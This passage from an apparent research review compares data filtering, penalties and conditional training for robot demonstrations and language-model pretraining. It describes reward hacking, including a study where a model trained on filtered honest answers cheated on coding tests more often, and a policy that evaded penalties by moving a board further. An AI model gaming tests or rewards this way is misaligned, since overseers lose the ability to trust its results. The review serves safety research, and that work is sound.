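In *DISCODEMO*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) compare a soft penalty with a hard filter. They start from 20 human demonstrations per task and train a program in simulation to generate successful robot-arm demonstrations, which other robots then learn from. The penalty lowers the program's reward when the arm touches something it shouldn't or jams a part during insertion. The filter discards finished runs in which unwanted contact exceeded 50 newtons at any moment or stayed above 20 newtons for 0.15 seconds. It also discards runs that exceed limits on insertion force or container movement.

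The penalty resembles reweighting because it makes rough runs less common without excluding any. Park and colleagues measured unwanted contact in newton-seconds, which combine force and duration, and the container's movement in centimeters.

| Method | Banana into bowl: contact | Banana into bowl: bowl moved | Peg into board: contact | Peg into board: board moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 21.3 | 1.37 | 73.0 | 10.48 |
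| Penalty only | 15.1 | 1.32 | 22.9 | 13.13 |
| Filter only | 8.1 | 1.06 | 3.3 | 2.20 |
| Both | 6.8 | 1.04 | 1.2 | 5.89 |

The filter reduced contact more than the penalty did, because the reward for finishing the task can outweigh a penalty. Some of the filter's advantage is automatic, because the filter rejects runs using nearly the same measurements that appear in the table.

The board moved further with the penalty than without it (last column), both without the filter (13.1 cm against 10.5) and with it (5.9 against 2.2). The penalty covered contact and jamming but not movement of the board, and the program had apparently found ways to avoid the penalized harms that moved the board more. Similarly, an employer who reduces the weight of false dinner claims could find that the agent files more doubtful taxi claims.

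The penalty did raise the share of successful runs that passed the filter, from 31% to 50% in the banana task and from 24% to 46% in the peg task. The filter's density cap relative to the program's own successful runs therefore fell from about 3.2 to 2 in the banana task and from about 4.2 to 2.2 in the peg task, which leaves more room for selection afterward.

These measurements describe only the demonstrations. Park and colleagues judged the robots that learned from them by how often and how quickly they succeeded, so the comparison doesn't show whether cleaner demonstrations made the robots' behavior cleaner.

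### Demonstrators who broke no rules

A perfect filter would reduce both the violation rate β and the limit β/q to zero. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) provides a check on this. For each of four simulated tasks, Papadopoulos and Vouros collected 40 demonstrations from people using a keyboard, all with zero safety cost. The agents could practice in the simulator but never saw the safety costs.

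The table shows the average safety cost per episode for SafeQIL, the paper's method, and three comparisons. The imitation agent earned reward only for behaving like the people. The reward-only agent ignored the demonstrations.

| Task | People | SafeQIL | Imitation agent | Reward-only agent | Lowest cost of any agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching goals | 0 | 34 | 45 | 49 | 34 |
| Circling inside a boundary | 0 | 29 | 34 | 392 | 5 |
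| Pressing buttons | 0 | 70 | 98 | 299 | 35 |
| Pushing an object | 0 | 57 | 88 | 245 | 56 |

Learning from clean demonstrations usually helped a lot, but every trained agent incurred some cost in every task. Safer agents also tended to accomplish less. In the button task, the agent with the lowest cost had an average reward of −14, compared with 14 for the people. SafeQIL earned less reward than the people in three of the four tasks.

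Clean demonstrations contain no examples of what to avoid. If someone steers around a hazard, the recording shows the route but not the reason for it, so an agent can't easily tell a dangerous place from a harmless one that nobody had reason to visit. SafeQIL therefore estimates how much each situation resembles the demonstrations and lowers the value of unfamiliar ones. This makes the agent more cautious everywhere, even in safe places.

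Small errors add to the problem because an agent that drifts slightly off course reaches situations the people never faced, where it has no demonstration of how to get back.

These agents aren't quantilizers, and most of them were also pursuing the task's reward. The imitation agent wasn't pursuing that reward, but its costs still ranged from 34 to 98. Selection for a high task score can't explain those costs, so most of them probably came from errors in learning. Forty clean runs are also consistent with people breaking the rule in up to about 7% of runs.

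Seo and colleagues found something similar with a real wheeled robot. One operator used a joystick to drive it around obstacles 114 times, including ten deliberately fast runs and ten deliberately careful ones. A robot that learned only from the careful runs still spent 3.8% of its time too close to obstacles and took 36 seconds to reach the goal. A robot trained on filtered data took about 16 seconds but spent 6.4% of its time too close, and it reached the goal without a collision in only 6 of 10 trials.

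DexDICE succeeded in all ten trials, in about 17 seconds on average, and never came too close. Ten trials are few, though, and a robot with a 25% chance of coming too close in each trial would still have about a 6% chance of never doing so in ten.

### Measuring closeness to a prohibition

None of these studies measures how far permitted behavior stays from what is prohibited. They count violations, add up the penalties assigned to them, or record whether the robot finished its task. Seo and colleagues come closest, because they define a violation by distance. But they count only the time spent inside the unsafe zone, so a robot that always passed one centimeter outside it would score as well as one that kept a meter away. Park and colleagues measure how hard the arm touches things, but not how close it comes to things it doesn't touch. The distance in GiB is measured from typical behavior,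 which may itself be close to what is prohibited.

This gap matters most where the reward encourages the agent to get close to a safety limit. In the circling task, which both Burnwal and colleagues and Papadopoulos and Vouros used, the agent gets the most reward by moving as near to the boundary as possible. An agent that learned to avoid every violation would still have a reason to move right along the boundary. The speed-limit tasks have a similar incentive. They reward moving fast and count only speeds above the limit as unsafe, so an agent at 99% of the limit has the same perfect safety record as one at 50%.

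These experiments can show that cleaning the data reduces violations, but not whether the remaining acts move further from the limit or stay just inside it. This would be easy to measure because the simulations already track speed and position. Researchers could compare how far agents stay from the limit before and after cleaning the data.

### Cleaning what a language model reads

Developers of language models clean text rather than recordings of movement. An early comparison is *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, by Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023). They trained small models on text that an automatic scorer had rated for toxicity, personal information or badly formatted code, and compared ordinary training with five alternatives:

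- Filtering drops documents with poor scores.
- Two kinds of reweighting give better-scoring text more influence.
- Unlikelihood training actively lowers the probability of bad passages.
- Conditional training keeps all the text but puts a marker for "good" or "bad" in front of each passage. Users then ask the finished model for text that follows the "good" marker.

Conditional training gave the best overall balance, cutting unwanted text by up to a factor of ten while keeping performance on other tasks about the same. One likely reason is that a model trained on labeled examples of both acceptable and unwanted text can learn how they differ. Filtering removes whole documents, including any useful text in them, and the model never learns what was wrong with the bad passages.

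Generating text after the "good" marker works like conditioning on a prompt, except that a scorer supplies the label. For expense claims, the designer could keep the false and stretched claims in the training data, have auditors label the claims, and build γ only from what the model predicts after an "approved" label.

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these ideas. It filters harmful text, rewrites some of it in a safer context, adds examples of refusals, and marks harmful passages. Together, these steps lowered the success rate of harmful requests from about 39% to about 8%, with no loss on general tasks. The combined result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from filtering.

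The case for filtering alone is stronger when the goal is to remove knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats before training. The resulting models resisted later attempts to teach them the subject, through up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They could still use the dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt.

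Rule-bending is much harder to remove by filtering data than knowledge of how to make a pathogen. Few people could work out how to make a pathogen from general knowledge, but anyone who understands expense forms can work out how to pad one. Removing every false claim from the data would therefore still leave a model able to pad claims, and a search for the highest reimbursement could rediscover padding.

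There is some evidence for keeping some bad data. For *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues trained small models on ordinary web text mixed with different amounts of toxic text from the forum 4chan. Models trained on more toxic text were more toxic by default, but they also had a more distinct internal representation of toxicity. After the researchers adjusted the models' internal activity to reduce toxicity, those trained on some toxic text had a better balance of low toxicity and general ability.

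That benefit depends on the later correction, because a quantilizer that sampled directly from the uncorrected model would have a more contaminated base distribution γ. A designer could get some of the benefit safely by training the filter on the violations while keeping them out of γ.

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, by Azarbal and colleagues (2025), shows that even a filter that catches every bad example can fail. They gave a language model coding problems with a prompt that encouraged it to cheat on the tests. They deleted every answer in which it cheated, removed the prompt, and trained the model on the remaining answers. The model then cheated more often than it had before training.

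The filter checked the answers but not the reasoning. Azarbal and colleagues found that the remaining examples contained more reasoning about cheating than usual, even though each ended in an honest answer. They conclude that the model learned to reason this way, which sometimes led it to cheat on new problems.

Ordinary human records may contain less of this, because nobody urged the people in them to cheat and a finished expense form contains no reasoning. The risk grows if the designer adds emails or notes to explain how people decided. An employee might spend three paragraphs working out whether a family dinner could pass as a client dinner before deciding not to claim it. A filter that checked only the form would keep that record as an example of good conduct.
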